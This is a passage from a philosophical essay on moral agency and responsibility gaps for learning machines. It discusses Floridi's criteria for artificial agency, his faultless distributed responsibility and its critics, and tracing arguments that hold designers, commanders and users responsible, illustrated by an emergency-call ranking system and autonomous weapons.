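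Floridi and Sanders hold that agency always depends on the level of abstraction. At a very coarse level, where all we can observe is that something has effects, a person is no different from an earthquake. They therefore choose a level at which an agent must have three features:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to its surroundings and can act on them.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
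- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes, so that it seems to learn from experience.

Floridi's 2013 book restates the paper and applies these criteria to what an observer could see through a video camera in 30 seconds:

| What the camera shows | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | no | no |
| Pendulum | no | yes | no |
| Solar system | no | yes | yes |
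| Postbox | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no | yes |
| Juggernaut (a huge, unstoppable vehicle) | yes | yes | no |
| Person | yes | yes | yes |

Only the person counts as an agent at this level. The answers could change at a different level. For example, a rock would be interactive if the observer could watch it erode.

The book's most useful example is a machine made of matchboxes, described by Donald Michie in 1961, that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has a matchbox for each of 304 possible positions, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. For each of the machine's moves, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. If the machine loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. If the game is a draw, he duplicates those beads, and if the machine wins, he quadruples them. After enough games, the machine never loses.

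Someone who watches a single game can't tell that the machine learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can look inside the boxes sees that the operator is just adding and removing beads by a fixed rule, so at that level the machine isn't adaptable and doesn't count as an agent.

Floridi thinks the tournament level is appropriate for most modern software because its users can't read the code. This may be true for users, but it is a problem when deciding whom to blame, because developers often can inspect the code. If there is no agent at the level available to developers, it is hard to see how they could excuse themselves by pointing to one.

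Floridi partly answers this by arguing that if a program stopped being a moral agent once someone found a level of abstraction at which its behaviour traced back to its designer, neuroscience might one day show that people aren't moral agents either. He adds that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, which they have to justify, so the choice isn't arbitrary. But a level that hides what the developer could see is a poor choice for finding out who was to blame for a harm.

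### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent very broadly, as any agent that can do moral good or evil. In the book's version of their example, a camera shows two agents, H and W, looking after hospital patients. Both monitor the patients, make flexible decisions, and revise their procedures according to which treatments worked. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is a program. Floridi argues that if you can't tell which is which, you should accept that both are moral agents.

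Floridi considers the objection that programs have no goals. He replies that they can behave in goal-directed ways, so goals wouldn't distinguish H from W. Another objection is that programs have no intentions. He replies that we can't directly observe anyone's intentions, and that we need them only to decide whether an agent is responsible. A third objection is that programs aren't free, and he replies that an adaptable program could have acted differently. This last reply seems too easy, because the matchbox machine could also have acted differently if the operator had drawn a different bead.

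Floridi thinks the only objection with real strength is that programs can't be responsible for what they do. He grants that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame them, but he thinks the objection confuses responsibility with accountability. An agent is *accountable* for something good or evil if it is the source, but it is *responsible* only if it also has the right intentional states, so that it could deserve praise or blame.

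A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, although for the dog it is just a game. A human can be in a similar position. In the Greek myth, Oedipus kills his father and marries his mother without knowing who they are, after doing his best to avoid this. Floridi counts both as accountable but not responsible.

"Accountable" is a confusing word for this. Being accountable usually means having to explain what you did, which is closer to answerability, and a dog can't do that. Floridi's accountability is more like causal responsibility, but limited to agents that meet his criteria and to effects that matter morally. On this reading, the claim that programs can be fully accountable is much less surprising, but it does not settle who should explain the harm, pay for it or be punished.

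The distinction lets people judge and correct a program without first finding a culprit. Floridi and Sanders propose doing this with a moral threshold. They choose something to measure, set a limit, and call the agent morally good if it stays within the limit and evil if it doesn't. For an email filter, the measure could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For a hospital thermostat that responds to patients' condition, it could be how far the patients' well-being is from the desired level.

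In the emergency-call case, a learning system ranked a man's call too low, and he died of a heart attack. A threshold there might limit the share of heart attacks that the system fails to rank as urgent. If the system exceeded that limit, Floridi's remedies would be to monitor and modify it, disconnect it, or delete it without a backup. He notes that antivirus software already does much the same to infected files.

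Floridi says that people have to use their ethical judgement to set the limit for evaluating a program. At the emergency line, somebody would have to decide how many missed heart attacks are acceptable, and the man's family could ask that person to defend the figure.

Floridi is less clear about the makers. He says that calling a program a moral agent "does not relieve the creator of that agent of responsibility", but later concludes that artificial agents can do evil for which no human being is responsible. The two claims are compatible if makers are responsible for how they design an agent but not for everything it does. That leaves the size of the responsibility gap open, though, because a harmful action may result from careless design. Floridi also thinks that makers need to take more care as their agents become more powerful, and that perhaps they should never build some kinds.

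### The Good Will

In *Information Technologies and the Tragedy of the Good Will* (2006), Floridi turns from machines to people. He describes the Good Will, a person who sincerely wants to do the right thing and always acts on her own moral judgement. She wants to be well informed, but her time, memory and energy are limited, and her responsibility grows as she learns more.

An agent's situation becomes tragic when her information and her power don't match. Oedipus has power, and even becomes a king, but he lacks the information that would let him avoid his fate. Cassandra can foresee the destruction of Troy but lacks the power to prevent it, because the god Apollo has cursed her so that nobody believes her warnings.

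Floridi thinks there is no tragedy without good will. The Roman poet Lucretius describes the pleasure of standing safely on shore and watching a ship in trouble. Miranda, in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, sees what looks like a similar disaster and suffers with the people on board. She wishes she had been a god so that she could have stopped it.

According to Floridi, information technology makes both kinds of tragedy more common. It gives humanity as a whole more power to prevent harm, and so more responsibility, but people may not know how to use that power. It also shows individuals a constant stream of suffering that they can't do much about. In August 2003, *The Economist* described technology for detecting tsunamis early enough to evacuate people. The Indian Ocean had no warning system on December 26, 2004, when a tsunami killed about a quarter of a million people around its shores while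 well-meaning people all over the world could only watch.

In their 2001 paper, Floridi and Sanders describe the makers of artificial agents as fallible, only partly knowledgeable and possibly malevolent, and say they may work at cross-purposes. It isn't surprising if such creators make harmful things, so artificial evil doesn't raise the same puzzle as evil in a world made by a perfect God.

### Technical agents as a third layer

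Together, these papers suggest that technical agents form a third layer between benevolent people and ignorant or selfish ones. Floridi's own phrase, in the 2013 book, is "third category of evil", not "third layer". On this view, both good and bad people act through technical agents, which have no good or ill will of their own but still affect how much good or harm results.

Suppose everyone involved with the emergency line wants to save lives. The managers are like Oedipus, because they have the power to retest the system or switch it off but don't know that it has become worse at recognising unusual heart attacks. A junior analyst who has noticed the problem but can't get anyone to listen is like Cassandra. The caller still dies, because what happens to him depends on the system's ranking.

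Suppose instead that the developer skipped some tests to save money, but the system happens to learn well and saves many lives. The result is better even though the developer's motives are worse. Good intentions often went wrong before there were computers, but a technical agent's behaviour can keep changing after everyone has made their decisions, so the result may depend even less on what anyone intended.

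The same layer can help good people do more good. In the 2006 paper, Floridi argues that no individual could have prevented the tsunami deaths, but that humanity as a whole could have. He therefore proposes "global artificial agents" to combine the efforts of many well-meaning individuals. These agents include states, charities, international organisations and companies, and are often made up of both people and software.

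His main example is the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which eight economists, four of them Nobel laureates, met in 2004 to rank ways to spend $50 billion on helping developing countries. They put restricting the spread of HIV/AIDS at the top. The ranking could help a well-meaning person decide what to support, but economists produced it, so it isn't much evidence about what programs or robots can do.

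The picture of layers can also mislead because the layers overlap. A hospital service is an artificial agent on Floridi's account, but it is also full of people. People are involved throughout the process, not just at either end. They design the technical agent, watch how it performs, and can often turn it off. If the managers had known that the ranking missed heart attacks and had done nothing, they would be to blame in the ordinary way, however autonomous the system was.

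It can also be hard to tell whether someone is really an Oedipus. Floridi says well-meaning people are tempted to avoid distressing information, and discusses the many Germans who asked no questions about Nazi crimes. If managers avoid error reports because they would rather not know, their ignorance doesn't excuse them.

In his account of artificial evil, Floridi doesn't say which of these people should put things right when nobody is at fault. In later work, he proposes holding everyone in the causal network responsible, even if they are not at fault.

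### Objections to calling artefacts moral agents

OEB Insights' *On Good and Evil* (2023) rejects the claim that technology is neutral, and the conclusion that laws should therefore cover only the uses of AI and not its design. The critics can agree with both points and still deny that programs are moral agents.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing, takes this position. Floridi and Sanders quote her view that ethical problems about computers are new versions of familiar ones, and that "ethical issues are always about human beings". In a 2006 article, *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents*, she argued that computer systems lack the mental states needed to intend an action, although their behaviour reflects the intentions of the people who design and use them.

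Floridi and Sanders reply that just extending traditional ethics would not have revealed artificial evil. This won't persuade Johnson, who doesn't think artificial evil needs its own category. Floridi gives a stronger reply in his book, that it is often impossible to trace a program's actions back to particular people. Large teams write software, using components of uncertain origin, and programs can interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

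This shows that a program's action may not match anyone's intention. No one at the emergency line intended the man's call to rank low. But Johnson's argument doesn't require anyone to intend each action. It is enough that people intended to install a system that ranks calls by a method they couldn't fully predict.

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma objects that accountability is central to the meaning of "moral agency" and makes sense only for conscious beings. On this view, praise and punishment are rational responses only to someone who can feel things like pride and shame.

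Much of this disagreement is verbal. Floridi agrees that it makes no sense to praise or blame a program, and he uses "accountable" for something that doesn't require consciousness. But Himma has a point about Floridi's talk of "censuring" programs. Floridi says correcting a program is no more a punishment than building higher banks along a river to prevent a flood. If so, "censure" just means maintenance, and it would be clearer to call it that. Himma's objection is a bigger problem for philosophers who go further than Floridi and argue that machines could be fully responsible.

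Brey (2014) instead calls the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", and studies how artefacts play this role without treating them as moral agents. He allows that future robots may be able to deliberate about morality, but expects them still to lack important features of human agents.

Calling the ranking system a moral factor keeps most of what is useful in Floridi's account. Investigators could still identify the system as a source of harm, measure its errors and fix it, and no one would be tempted to think that it had taken the blame. One disadvantage is that a speed bump could be a moral factor too. Floridi's criteria pick out the artefacts that learn and act on their own, which are the ones that cause trouble for theories of responsibility. But calling these artefacts adaptive moral factors would distinguish them just as well.

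*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues against Floridi and Sanders with their own method, using levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It also asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible, and says that Floridi and Sanders haven't explored this deeply. This criticism is fair, because we can use their criteria to determine whether a program is adaptable, but not how much adaptability would excuse its designer.

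Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information, argues in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* (2008) that making every agent that causes good or evil accountable for it dilutes the concept of morality. He also asks why anyone would want to create artificial moral agents when there are already six billion human ones. That question is irrelevant if programs that meet Floridi's criteria are already in use. The worry about dilution is more serious, because people may take "morally accountable" to mean that someone to blame has been found.

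Floridi answers that critics should suggest a better level of abstraction. He thinks that appealing to freedom or intentions explains something obscure by something more obscure. But these ideas are hard to avoid in this debate, and Floridi himself needs intentional states to separate responsibility from accountability.

Capurro also attacks the theory of value behind Floridi's account. Floridi thinks that everything that exists, considered as information, has some worth in itself. He calls all these things together the "infosphere" and their destruction or impoverishment "entropy". An action is evil, on his view, if it increases entropy. Capurro holds that things have value only because people value them. He also objects that Floridi's principles would forbid deleting viruses and spam.

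Capurro reprints Floridi's reply that "entropy" here has nothing to do with the scientific concept and that the principles don't forbid deleting a virus. This clarifies the word, but it doesn't explain why deleting a virus isn't a kind of destruction. Floridi and Sanders give a better answer in their 2001 paper, where they say that deleting data can be good or bad and that someone has to make a value judgement. People interested in responsibility gaps can ignore this dispute, because the man who called the emergency line was harmed on any theory of value.

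Floridi has since put the difference between acting and thinking at the centre of his view of AI. He and Sanders had already warned in 2001 that people might be unable to build truly intelligent artificial agents but could certainly give them plenty of autonomy, and that the risk lay in this imbalance. In a 2023 article about ChatGPT and similar language models, he called AI "agency without intelligence", meaning that these systems can succeed at tasks a person would need intelligence to do, without having any themselves.

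This claim is debatable, and it becomes harder to defend as AI systems solve more difficult problems. But the account of artificial evil doesn't depend on it, because a very intelligent system could still cause harm nobody intended and might be unable to feel shame. The claim matters more for the excuses people can give, because if the hospital's managers agree with Floridi that the ranking system understands nothing, they can't also say they trusted its judgement.

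## Floridi on holding everyone in a network responsible without fault

After his work on artificial evil, Floridi wrote two articles about outcomes that many people and programs cause together. The articles discuss who should put things right when nobody is at fault.

### When harmless actions add up to harm

*Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) begins with a comparison to knowledge. Suppose one person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows only that the car isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but together they have enough information to work it out.

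Floridi thinks good and evil can emerge from many interactions that are each morally neutral. He calls such an outcome a distributed moral action. By "neutral" he means having no moral significance, or too little to matter.

Most of his examples have good outcomes. Britain's Co-operative Bank offered credit cards through which it gave a charity £15 when a customer opened an account and 25p for every £100 spent. Buying groceries with one was hardly an act of charity, but the Oxfam cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. The best-known example with a bad outcome is the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder grazes a few animals on shared land and together they ruin it.

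Floridi sets aside cases in which the harm is just the sum of individual wrongs. The capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is probably one of these, because somebody left the ferry's doors open. But he doesn't specify how much an action has to matter before it stops being morally neutral. If an engineer skips one minor test, we could call that neutral or slightly wrong. If it was slightly wrong, we can blame her a little in the ordinary way, and we may not need a new theory.

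Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, explains why traditional ethics has trouble with distributed moral actions. His main point is that intention doesn't carry over from actions to their effects:

- If Alice means to cause *a*, and *a* causes *b*, it doesn't follow that she means to cause *b*.
- If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*.

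For example, the developer of an emergency-call system may intend to build something that improves with new data, while the hospital managers intend to get ambulances out faster. The system may then learn to rank unusual heart attacks too low, which neither the developer nor the managers intended.

According to Floridi, traditional ethics focuses on individual intentions because it is mainly concerned with rewarding and punishing individuals. Nobody intends a distributed moral action, he argues, so nobody can fairly be punished for it, and traditional ethics offers little beyond that. But we also blame people for negligence. The developer didn't intend the bad ranking but may still be to blame if it should have foreseen the problem. Fewer distributed harms therefore leave a responsibility gap than Floridi's argument suggests.

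Floridi proposes starting with whoever the action affects. He imagines a very simple system, like a vending machine, with four possible states, and stipulates that one is evil, two neutral and one good. Someone who can see only the current state can still judge whether things have got better or worse, without knowing who pressed the buttons or why. He compares this to paying attention to the food and ignoring the cook.

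### The procedure

Floridi pictures a society as a neural network. Past events are the input, the people and programs are the units, and the distributed moral action is the output. He then proposes five steps:

1. Identify the distributed moral action.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Make every agent in the network equally and fully responsible for it, by default.
4. Correct the outcome.
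5. Repeat until the outcome is good enough.

Floridi calls this faultless responsibility. Each agent is fully responsible, meaning responsible for the whole outcome rather than a share of it. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener quotes, points out that someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, so adding people doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone's shares of responsibility add up to 100%.

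The third step adapts back propagation, a method for training neural networks. A programmer compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards to find how each connection affected the error, and adjusts the connections. Floridi thinks societies can make similar adjustments with laws, codes of conduct, incentives and nudges.

But the comparison doesn't really support equal responsibility. Back propagation calculates how much the error would change if each connection changed slightly, and adjusts the connections accordingly. It doesn't adjust a connection if changing it wouldn't affect the error. Making every agent equally and fully responsible is more like adjusting every connection by the maximum amount, which would ruin most networks.

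Floridi also borrows from strict liability, which often covers damage by animals or defective products. The animal case is useful to him because the keeper is liable for an agent that has no moral intentions. Faultless responsibility likewise requires showing only that something bad happened and which agents caused it. But he treats the law only as an inspiration, and he keeps responsibility with the individual agents, whereas corporate liability places it on the company as a whole.

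Finally, Floridi borrows the idea of common knowledge from logic. A group has common knowledge of a rule when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create common knowledge. If all the agents know in advance that they will all be held responsible, they may restrain themselves and each other, which may prevent the harm.

An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it wasn't involved in the interactions that led to the outcome. This reverses the usual burden of proof. An organisation can't benefit from keeping poor records, because it needs good ones to show that it had no part in the harm.

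The procedure does not specify which outcomes are good. Floridi says it belongs to a society's "infraethics", his term for the arrangements that make good or bad actions easier without being good or bad in themselves. Trust, privacy and transparency are other examples. Floridi notes that even a society of Nazi fanatics could have high levels of trust. He compares infraethics to pipes, which can improve the flow of water but not its quality.

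An important limitation of holding everyone in a network responsible is that whether we should want it depends on who decides what needs correcting. A dictatorship could announce that everyone who helps to produce a banned newspaper will be fully responsible for it, including the firm that supplies the paper. The suppliers would soon start policing the journalists, and the procedure would be working as designed.

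### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the procedure with two decisions of the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side if they don't endanger anyone, but not three. In 1948, the court ruled that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are entirely responsible, not just the one who joined, because any of them could easily have put things right.

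The other case is from 1931. The law allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede outside the harbours, and a fourth boat tied up next to three others. This time, the court held only the fourth boat responsible, because it would have been much harder for the other three to move.

The first three boats escaped responsibility because they had too little control. That excuse differs from the one in Floridi's procedure, which requires an agent to show that it wasn't involved. All four boats were involved, since there can't be a row of four without them.

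The cyclists are not a clear example of responsibility without fault either. Each could have braked and presumably knew the rule. Unless the police stopped them immediately, they all met the ordinary conditions of control and knowledge, and the two who stayed beside the third were at fault for not dropping back. Both rulings therefore fit the traditional view that people are responsible for what they could have avoided.

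Floridi partly accepts this. He says that applying the procedure takes judgement, and that responsibility can be proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the outcome. For example, one of the three boats might be easy to move. Or the two original cyclists' bicycles might be chained together, so that neither cyclist can get away from the third, and they might be on their way to a locksmith to have the chain cut. These exceptions are sensible, but the more of them he allows, the closer his view gets to the one he wants to replace.

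Floridi's default is more useful when several people have control together but none of them has it alone. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses two factories, where waste from either one is enough to kill the fish. Neither factory can save the fish by itself, so neither is responsible if responsibility requires being able to prevent the harm alone. Floridi's default would make both responsible, which seems right. But Thompson reaches the same answer while still requiring fault, because he rejects the excuse that somebody else would have caused the harm anyway.

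### The emergency call under Floridi's procedure

If the developer, the hospital service and the dispatcher in the emergency-call case had all taken reasonable care, the caller's death would be a distributed moral action. All three would be fully responsible for it, and so would the ranking system if it counts as an agent.

They would then have to correct the problem. The service could order tests that include heart attacks without chest pain, the developer could limit how far the ranking can change between tests, and dispatchers could get clearer rules about when to override the ranking. If the system still missed too many heart attacks, they would have to try something else.

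One advantage is that people can fix the line without waiting for an inquiry into who was at fault. Another is that the managers have a reason to listen to a junior analyst who notices the ranking getting worse, because they will be responsible if she is right.

It is harder to say where the network ends. The system learned from earlier callers, so their calls helped cause its mistake. If fewer of them had mentioned chest pain when having heart attacks, the system might have ranked this man higher. Nobody would want to hold those callers responsible for his death, but they can't show that they weren't involved. Floridi leaves the choice of a theory of causation to future work, and without one the second step could include almost anybody.

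The dispatcher's case raises a more realistic worry. She was involved, since she sent the ambulance elsewhere, but she had only seconds to decide and no way to check the ranking. The default alone would make her as responsible as the managers who could have ordered new tests, but the reasoning in the boats case would excuse her, or at least reduce her responsibility.

### Responsibility as a cost

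The case for giving everyone full responsibility is mostly about incentives. Floridi argues that when more people are responsible for a harm, some of them will more likely call for caution. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work and how it could go wrong.

Suppose five organisations run a system together, and there is a 30% chance that it will cause a harm of 100. One of them can reduce the chance to 10% by spending 10 on extra tests. The tests are worth it, since they reduce the expected harm from 30 to 10.

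If each organisation bears a fifth of the harm, the one that could run the tests would save only 4 by running them, which is less than the tests cost, so it doesn't run them. If it bears the full harm, it would save 20, so it runs them. Dividing responsibility can therefore leave everyone with too little reason to act, and full responsibility solves that problem.

But there is still a 10% chance of harm after the tests. If every organisation is fully responsible, each expects to lose 10 from this risk. If each gains only 8 from taking part, they will all leave, even though together they gain 40.

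| Arrangement | Are the tests run? | Do the organisations stay? | Total gain, minus tests and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bears a fifth | No | Yes, since each gains 8 and expects to lose 6 | 10 |
| Each bears the full harm | They would be | No, since each gains 8 and expects to lose at least 10 | 0 |
| Best possible result | Yes | Yes | 20 |

On these numbers, holding each organisation fully responsible is worse than dividing responsibility among them, even though it gives them a better incentive to run the tests. This is because all five organisations count the same expected harm of 10, so together they act as if it were 50.

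Floridi recognises that people might leave. He says nobody would use common land if using it even once made them fully responsible for ruining it. He proposes designing incentives for taking reasonable risks, such as insurance. This would work in the example if being responsible only meant paying. The victim needs compensation only once, so the five could share a policy for about 2 each, plus 2 each for the tests, and all still come out ahead. However, an insurer can't explain a death to the family on their behalf. For that, he suggests only "a better understanding of an agent's duties", which isn't much help to an organisation deciding whether to stay.

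He also worries that cautious people will do more than their share. Reckless drivers are often safe on a motorway because most other drivers are careful, and some cyclists might never ride in pairs in case a third joins them. Floridi suggests holding people individually responsible for their recklessness, adjusting responsibility to what each agent could have avoided, and relying on careful people to put pressure on the others.

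These remedies could help, but if careful organisations are the first to leave, the ones that remain may be more dangerous. Excusing agents who weren't involved makes this worse. A developer that withdraws a good ranking system has no part in what happens on the emergency line afterwards, so it escapes responsibility even if its system would have saved lives.

The calculation also assumes that being responsible burdens people. Yet Floridi says the aim is to prevent evil and encourage good, "not in blaming or punishing agents". If responsibility brings no blame, punishment or financial liability, it is unclear why it would change anyone's behaviour. If it brings any of these, he has to explain why innocent people should bear it.

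### Is it fair?

Floridi accepts that making people responsible for something they didn't intend may seem unfair, and even contrary to their basic rights. He gives two replies.

One reply is that life is sometimes unfair in this way, and people are responsible for terrible outcomes they could not have prevented. Floridi cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who calls this "outcome responsibility" and argues that it holds even in cases of bad luck, because acting is enough to make someone responsible for the results.

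This view has some merit. It would be strange if a careful driver who killed a child felt no more involved than a passer-by. People also often take credit for lucky successes, so it would be a bit convenient if they disowned all their unlucky failures. Floridi also wants agents to share the praise for good outcomes. But the dispatcher probably gets little praise for the thousands of calls that the system ranks correctly, so it seems unfair to make her fully responsible for the one it ranks wrongly.

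He also replies that the rule is less unfair if everybody knows about it beforehand. Dutch cyclists know what will happen if a third rider joins them, so they can take care to avoid it. This is a good reply when people can act on the warning, but it doesn't help the dispatcher much, because she would know she was responsible for the ranking and still couldn't check it. She could resign, but Floridi concedes in a footnote that a highly successful executive can afford to quit in protest when a young employee can't.

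He also argues that the proposal is realistic, because we already blame chief executives, generals and prime ministers for mistakes by subordinates that they knew nothing about. He thinks spreading this responsibility over everyone relevant would be an improvement. But leaders are a special case, because they usually chose the job, have the power to change how their organisation works, and receive money and status in return. Our willingness to blame them is some evidence that responsibility can go with authority, but much weaker evidence that responsibility should extend to everyone who had a causal role.

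### Is it still moral responsibility?

A critic could accept that Floridi's procedure is a useful way to manage risk but say that it has nothing to do with moral responsibility, even though Floridi describes it in moral terms.

Kiener offers a way to resist this. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver still has to answer for what happened. He should acknowledge his part in it, explain what he did and assure the parents that he took care. If he said that the death was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them. The demand that he answer to them seems to be a moral one, and it doesn't depend on fault.

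But this argument supports something more limited than Floridi's proposal. For Kiener, people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The developer, the service and the dispatcher all had such a duty. The earlier callers didn't, so this condition gives the network the boundary it lacked. People can also avoid blame by showing that they took proper care, whereas proper care isn't an excuse in Floridi's procedure.

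Kiener also points out that when a great many people are responsible, it isn't feasible to hold them all responsible, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. This is a serious problem for Floridi, who says that a network can be as large as an entire society. A family might hear from every organisation that it shares the responsibility and still not get a proper explanation from any.

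Some philosophers who study autonomous weapons agree that faultless responsibility could make everyone more careful, but they doubt that it can justify praise or blame. One reason is that it may be impossible to reconstruct who shaped a weapon's behaviour, because the system is hard to understand or a government keeps the details secret. The burden of proof would help a little, since an organisation that hides its records can't use them to excuse itself. But investigators first need to know which organisations were in the network, and secrecy can hide that too.

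They also object that tracing causes doesn't reveal anyone's intentions. We might learn that fifty people contributed to a weapon killing civilians without finding anyone who deserves blame. They think this matters because blame is part of how we respond to a serious moral wrong. Sparrow describes relatives of the dead who want to know who decided on the killing and why, but these relatives would learn only who was involved.

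Floridi can reply that he never set out to find someone to blame. He wants ethics to shift its attention from the agent's interests to the harm the victim suffers. But his definition of responsibility doesn't fit this aim, because it says that agents who cause an outcome are morally answerable for it, and glosses "answerable" as "blameable/praisable". He would do better to drop "blameable". Faultless responsibility would then combine a duty to answer for the harm with a duty to help prevent the next one. Both duties are worth having, but neither fills a gap in blameworthiness, because giving innocent people a duty doesn't make them blameworthy.

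### Can programs be responsible too?

Floridi allows programs into the network if they meet essentially the same criteria for agency that he and Sanders proposed in 2004. The ranking system plausibly meets them, since it keeps adapting to new calls.

Floridi mentions Wikipedia's bots, which made about 15% of all edits to the site in 2014. They can make decisions without human intervention, but they depend on the people who program them and can switch them off. He says responsibility for the bots' mistakes is clearly a matter of distributed action, but he leaves the analysis for another article.

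A program can take part in some of Floridi's procedure. People can identify it as one of the causes and change how it behaves, as backpropagation does in a real neural network. The social side is more of a problem, because common knowledge is supposed to work by making agents want to avoid responsibility, and the ranking system has no such desire. A more sophisticated system might read the announcement and act on it, but that would show only that it can follow instructions. It still couldn't owe the man's family an apology, as the managers might.

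Calling the ranking system fully responsible is therefore misleading, but the damage is limited because holding the program responsible doesn't make the people less responsible. The managers are still fully responsible, so they can't excuse themselves by saying that the system was. The greater danger is that people will overlook this and treat a responsible machine as a substitute for a responsible person.

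This also makes the proposal hard to reconcile with Floridi's earlier work. In 2001, he and Sanders argued that makers are not necessarily responsible for what their autonomous agents do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2004 they dismissed as outdated the idea that there is always a person to hold accountable for what software does. But under the 2016 procedure, the maker of a harmful program is fully responsible by default, because building the program helped cause the harm.

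Part of the difference between Floridi's earlier and 2016 views is in how he uses the word "responsible". He used to call the mere source of a harm "accountable" but not "responsible". In 2016, he treats being the source as enough for responsibility. So he could say that makers of autonomous agents may be free of responsibility in the old sense, which involves blame, but still have it in the new sense.

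Floridi and Sanders had insisted that "ought" implies "can", and accepted that there can be evil for which nobody is to blame. Floridi now says that someone may be responsible for an outcome they could not have prevented. Under the new rule, even Oedipus would be responsible for killing his father, and if responsible agents are "blameable", we could blame him too.

The two views fit together only if faultless responsibility doesn't include blame. The developer of the ranking system would then have to explain the system's design to the man's family and help prevent another death. But if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, Floridi's earlier argument would still apply, and the family would have no one to blame.

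## The view that designers, deployers and users remain responsible

Floridi would hold people responsible for what a machine does even if they are not at fault. Sceptics about responsibility gaps see less need for a new kind of responsibility, because they think the ordinary kind already applies to the people who design, deploy and use these machines. They mostly accept that nobody may be able to predict or stop a learning machine at the moment it does harm. They deny that this excuses everyone, but their reasons differ and don't all support the same conclusion.

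### Answering for a risk

A man with epilepsy goes for a drive, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car when it hit her and didn't know he would have a seizure that day. Lauwaert and Oimann think he is still responsible, because he knew he might have one, weighed that risk against his wish to drive, and got into the car.

This is a tracing argument, which follows the harm back from a time when nobody had control to an earlier time when somebody did. Lauwaert and Oimann apply it to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to someone who travels in a self-driving car. Neither can predict when or where an accident will happen, but both know, or should know, what kinds of accident are possible. Lauwaert and Oimann say that anyone who thinks learning machines are different has to identify a difference that matters or explain what is wrong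 with our existing practice.

The example is persuasive partly because it leaves out some details. Suppose the man has had no seizures for ten years, takes his medication, and has his doctor's permission to drive. Most people would then call the injury a terrible accident, although he knew there was some risk of killing someone, as every driver does. To be blameworthy, he must also have been wrong to take that risk.

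Lauwaert and Oimann accept that relying on a machine can reduce a person's responsibility. A soldier who shoots someone with a pistol is largely responsible for the death. He is less responsible if he approves a drone strike on the wrong man because he relied on a false identification from a drone with a manufacturing defect. They also accept that there may be a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

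Tracing can lead to people other than the user. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a system or organisation does, from enablers, who design, maintain or regulate it. In one of their examples, safety officers at an industrial plant fail to put a safety measure in place, and a worker is injured. The plant's operators have an excuse, because putting the measure in place wasn't their job, but the safety officers don't. A fully self-driving car has only enablers, so if it crashes because its engineers were careless, they are to blame even if they were nowhere near it.

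The same reasoning answers the worry that companies could escape blame by using machines to do wrong. Someone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for setting it up.

Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion about military commanders while still requiring control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't.

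Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakenly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. She controlled whether an armed drone was choosing targets there, and so whether people in the region faced that risk, even though she didn't control whether it bombed those particular soldiers. After the same order, it could easily have chosen other targets or none.

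Himmelreich compares this to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but that is no excuse. Commanders usually have better intentions than killers, so he also describes a mountain rescue leader who orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The leader may have been right to order the attempt, but she still has to answer for that decision.

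Himmelreich points out that these three claims can't all be true:

- The commander had no control over the bombing of those soldiers.
- People are responsible only for what they control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of those soldiers.

Lauwaert and Oimann give up the claim that responsibility requires control. Himmelreich keeps it and says that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, not for that particular bombing. This implies that two commanders who gave the same order with the same information are equally responsible, even if only one of their drones killed anyone. That seems fair to the commanders, but relatives of the dead soldiers may want someone to answer for the deaths and not just for the risk.

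Control over a risk is also very easy to have. A mother who sends her son out to buy bread controls whether he faces traffic, but she isn't to blame if a speeding car hits him. Himmelreich recognises that control is only part of what makes someone responsible, and he leaves open how unlikely a harm must be before it no longer counts. His argument shows that the commander can't excuse herself by saying she had no control, but she may have other excuses.

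### Machines under supervision

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) doubts that these machines act on their own. He points out that someone who uses a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the harm it does, so unpredictability alone can't create a responsibility gap. For there to be a gap, the machine would also have to be an independent agent.

A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting independently. If the parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, Nyholm thinks the two are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. A self-driving car is like the child with the rake. It pursues a goal and follows traffic rules, but people chose the goal and the rules, and they can stop or update the car.

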